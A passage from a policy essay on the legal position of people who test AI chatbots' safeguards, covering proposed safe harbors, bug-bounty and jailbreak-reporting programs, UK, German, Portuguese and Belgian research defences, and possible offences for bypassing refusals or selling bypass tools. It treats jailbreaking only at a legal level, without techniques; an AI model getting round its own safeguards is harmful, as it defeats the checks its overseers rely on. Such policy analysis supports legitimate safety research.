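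Longpre and colleagues describe this as protection from civil claims, not from prosecution. It might also offer some protection from prosecution, because most computer misuse offences depend on a lack of permission, which is much harder to prove once the company has declared the research authorized. But no company can authorize a tester to generate sexual images of children. For tests that produce illegal content, Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

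Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to ban or otherwise penalize researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had wrongly closed. To tell researchers from impostors, a university or nonprofit could vet applicants, give them traceable keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as it does now but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Vetting gives researchers more certainty before they start, but amateurs without connections may find it hard to get approved. An appeals process is open to anyone, but researchers whose accounts are suspended have to stop their study while they wait for a decision.

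Someone planning a crime could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what the person did, so a criminal would gain nothing from the claim unless he had also followed the rules. That is a good answer for lawsuits, which come after the event, but it is less convincing for bans, because a company that investigates before closing a suspicious account may give a dangerous user time to finish.

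They consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw its protection from a tester whose results embarrassed it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

HackerOne, which runs programs that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for companies to adopt, on January 20 (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy change. The *Safe Harbor* covers tests of safety bypasses and unintended outputs, so it extends to research that the department's definition may leave out.

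An organization that adopts the promise should not decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith, and it may not later withdraw protection from work that qualified. If the two disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. HackerOne does not name anyone to decide if they still can't agree.

Organizations have to opt in to the AI version, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs. HackerOne lists General Motors, John Deere and Britain's Ministry of Defence among organizations that offer safe harbor of some kind, but names no adopters of the AI version. An adopter's program page displays a badge, but adoption doesn't add systems to the program's scope, so a researcher has to check both the badge and the list of systems in scope before sending a prompt.

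IBM (2025) protects research into security flaws that avoids harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". The Justice Department's definition has no equivalent of "and IBM". The phrase probably refers to damage to IBM's systems, but a tester who finds an embarrassing flaw may worry that IBM would count bad publicity as harm.

### Testers whom the providers invite

Providers also invite some testing. In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). Anthropic also invites testing of its safeguards through a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks.

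Researcher-access programs can offer free credits or deeper access to a model. Longpre and colleagues describe a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improves an applicant's chances. This is only an impression, but a company that selects the researchers who scrutinize it will find it hard to dispel.

Some companies also invite selected outsiders to test a model before releasing it. Longpre and colleagues object that these invitations are limited and can be self-selecting, and that evaluators chosen by the company they evaluate have a conflict of interest.

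Invited testers can examine a model before its public release, which a safe harbor alone would not allow an outsider to do. But a contract with invited testers gives permission only to the people it covers. It could even weaken the university researcher's position, because the provider could argue that it chose which testers to authorize and she was not among them. Uninvited testers are still useful, since they can investigate subjects that a provider left out of the agreed scope.

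### Britain's planned defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no general defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. The government announced in the King's Speech in May 2026 that a National Security Bill would include reform of the Act. In Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, a CyberUp Campaign spokesperson says the bill should be judged on whether it contains a clear and workable defence that covers vulnerability research and threat intelligence.

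The government's plans appear to be much narrower. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the proposals, who said the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before they could confirm it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, be British nationals and hold an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people hold one, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the sector.

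This defence probably wouldn't help the researcher who tests a chatbot, even if she had a British passport and the accreditation. Sending prompts to a model isn't scanning in the usual sense. She would also have to stop as soon as a prompt got past the safeguards, so she couldn't measure how often the model fails. The proposals also don't address whether a researcher who uses an AI agent to run tests is conducting them personally.

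The government reportedly worries that criminals would use a broad defence as cover. Science minister Patrick Vallance gave a similar reason for rejecting amendments in January 2025. According to The Record, the industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. The absence of such reports is modest evidence against the government's fear. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, objects that tying a defence to jobs or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

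The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. In late July 2026, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* described the National Security Bill as forthcoming, and no text of the defence is publicly known. Morning Star's *Corbyn warns of new Labour threat to freedoms* (2026) reported that ministers had begun to rush a National Security (State Threats) Bill through Parliament in June, but that appears to be a separate bill.

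### Defences in Germany, Portugal and Belgium

The German debate is largely about what each side should have to prove. Petersen and colleagues propose that the offences of spying on and intercepting data require an intention to cause harm. A researcher who promptly reported a flaw to the manufacturer would then have good evidence that she lacked that intention. Under the justice ministry's 2024 draft, by contrast, access would not have been unauthorised if the researcher meant to find and report a security flaw and the access was necessary to find it.

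Someone who broke into a stranger's files out of curiosity and told nobody would remain guilty under the ministry's draft but might not be under the proposal from Petersen and colleagues, which would leave the owner of the files less protected. But Petersen and colleagues point out that an investigation can bring legal fees, a house search and the loss of equipment, so a researcher may need protection well before trial. Germany's governing parties promised legal certainty for security research in their coalition agreement.

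Petersen and colleagues report that seven European states already expressly permit ethical hacking, and that two more do not prosecute it in certain circumstances. They consider Poland's law the most liberal of those they compared because it exempts anyone who acts solely to make systems secure.

Portugal added its defence in December 2025. A researcher must act with good intentions and no financial motive, cause no damage, and promptly report what she finds. The condition about financial motive could be a problem for someone hoping to collect a bounty. In Belgium, the researcher must intend no harm, do only what is necessary and proportionate, and promptly notify the national cybersecurity centre, which gives her an official record that she came forward.

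An amateur could meet most of these conditions because they concern conduct rather than credentials. But the defences are for finding security vulnerabilities, so someone testing for biased answers would face the same doubt as under the American policy. The defences also protect only against criminal liability, so a provider could still close the account of a researcher who qualifies for one.

| Protection | Who qualifies | Conduct covered | Liability removed | Who decides |
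|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Anyone | Good-faith security research | Federal prosecution under the CFAA | Federal prosecutors |
| Proposed legal safe harbor | Anyone who follows the reporting rules | Tests for any behaviour the provider forbids | Lawsuits by the provider | Not the provider alone; a court if necessary |
| Proposed technical safe harbor | Researchers who pass vetting or win an appeal | The same tests | Account bans | Ideally an independent reviewer |
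| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anyone testing an adopter's listed systems | Good-faith AI research | Legal action by the adopter | Both sides, by agreement |
| Testing by invitation | People the provider chooses | Work within the agreed scope | Claims and bans over permitted work | The provider, within the contract |
| Britain's reported plan | Accredited British nationals | Scanning, until they find a flaw | Conviction under the Computer Misuse Act | A court |
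| Portugal's defence | Anyone without a financial motive | Harmless testing, promptly reported | Criminal liability | Prosecutors and courts |
| Belgium's defence | Anyone without intent to harm | Necessary and proportionate testing, promptly reported | Criminal liability | Prosecutors and courts |

### New offences and sanctions

Britain has come close to punishing the means of getting round a safeguard where sexual images of children are concerned. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament defined "thing" to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form".

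An image model retrained to produce such pictures clearly qualifies. The definition might also cover a saved prompt written to get such pictures from an ordinary image generator, since a prompt is electronic information too. If so, a user could commit the offence just by keeping the prompt. That reading is untested, and the section was not yet in force in August 2026.

Testers of these systems will mostly need official permission. The Act contains defences for the intelligence agencies, the regulator Ofcom and people who can prove they acted to prevent or investigate crime. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a minister can also permit organizations to possess these tools to test what models can do. A memorandum to UK Parliament explains that developers otherwise can't tell when their safeguards fail. The BBC's *UK seeking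 to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the government intended this permission for technology companies and child safety charities. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extends the plan to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

Advance permission makes sense for tests involving material that is illegal even to possess, because someone posing as a tester could do serious harm and few outsiders need to run the tests. It would work badly for testing refusals in general, because thousands of people test chatbots and a minister could not sensibly approve each of them.

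Four U.S. senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, on August 5, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. The bill aims to stop foreign adversaries from copying the abilities of closed American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*, the bill would have the Commerce Department identify and publicly list foreign attackers and providers of fraudulent accounts. It would also let the government use export controls and sanctions against them, and let companies share information with the department confidentially.

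The bill is unlikely to affect the hobbyist, who wants one answer and isn't training a model. *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) describes the bill's target as "malign foreign actors", which should also exclude an American researcher who tests refusals. The seller is at greater risk, because the department could list him if he works from abroad and supplies fraudulent accounts to people who copy models. Depending on the sanctions it chose, his American customers might then break the law by paying him, even if they had never copied a model.

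A related bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, raises more concern about research. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports its aim but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate work. Academics who study models often collect thousands of answers, and some use those answers to train small models. These academics would be hard to distinguish from competitors under a law that identified theft by the number of queries, but easier to distinguish under one that also required intent to build a rival product.

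### Four ways to define an offence

A legislature that wanted to punish people for bypassing refusals could define the crime by the bypass itself, the user's intention, the resulting harm or the sale of bypass tools. The table applies the simplest version of each definition, with no exception for research, to the three users. It omits the seller's stolen keys, which are already illegal to use.

| What the law would punish | Hobbyist | Researcher | Seller |
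|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a safeguard | Guilty | Guilty, possibly many times over | Guilty |
| Bypassing a safeguard with intent to harm | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if he means his customers to do harm |
| Causing harm with the answer | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if he shares responsibility for a customer's crime |
| Selling tools for bypassing safeguards | Not guilty | Not guilty if she publishes for free | Guilty |

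An offence of bypassing a refusal would be the easiest to prove, because the provider's logs contain the refusal and what the user typed next. Police could also act before anyone got hurt, which matters if the user is looking for help with a biological weapon.

Making it a crime to bypass a refusal would in effect let AI companies write criminal law, because a company that changed what its model refuses would also change what its customers could go to prison for. A security professional whose legitimate question set off an overcautious filter might commit a crime by rewording it, while someone who asked a model without refusals the same question would not. Legislators could limit the offence to listed information, such as how to make a nerve agent, but if that information is dangerous enough to justify prison, it makes little sense to punish only the people whose chatbot refused first.

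Requiring intent to harm separates a researcher from an attacker who types the same words. Japan's virus offence, under which Hayashi was convicted, already has a similar requirement. Chat logs often contain evidence of a user's intent.

However, investigators may not know a person's intention until they have searched their devices, so an innocent researcher could still lose her laptop for months. The seller could also escape conviction by saying truthfully that he doesn't care what his customers do. To convict him, the law would have to cover people who know they are helping with a crime, as well as those who want it to happen.

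**Harm.** An offence that requires harm is the safest for testers but adds the least to existing law. Courts already punish people who use a chatbot's answer to attack a computer or threaten a neighbour. A legislature could treat the bypass as a reason for a longer sentence, although the bypass doesn't obviously make the victim's harm worse. The offence would also apply only after the harm had happened, which is too late for an attack that kills many people.

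**Sale of tools.** This version comes closest to separating the seller from the other two. It also focuses enforcement on someone who may supply hundreds of customers, and prosecutors can use his advertisements and payment records as evidence.

The main problem is defining a tool, because a company that sells AI developers software for testing safeguards is also selling a means of getting round them. Germany's ban on hacking tools has the same problem. Petersen and colleagues want the law to punish the use of a tool for a forbidden act instead. That would protect honest suppliers but make a seller harder to hold liable when customers did the bypassing.

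A better-drafted offence would require the seller to know that his buyers intended to commit crimes. It would still not cover someone who gave the same tool to a criminal gang for free, so legislators could extend it to free supply, with the same knowledge requirement. The researcher could then publish her prompts in an appendix without committing the offence, unless prosecutors could show she knew of someone who planned to use them for a crime.
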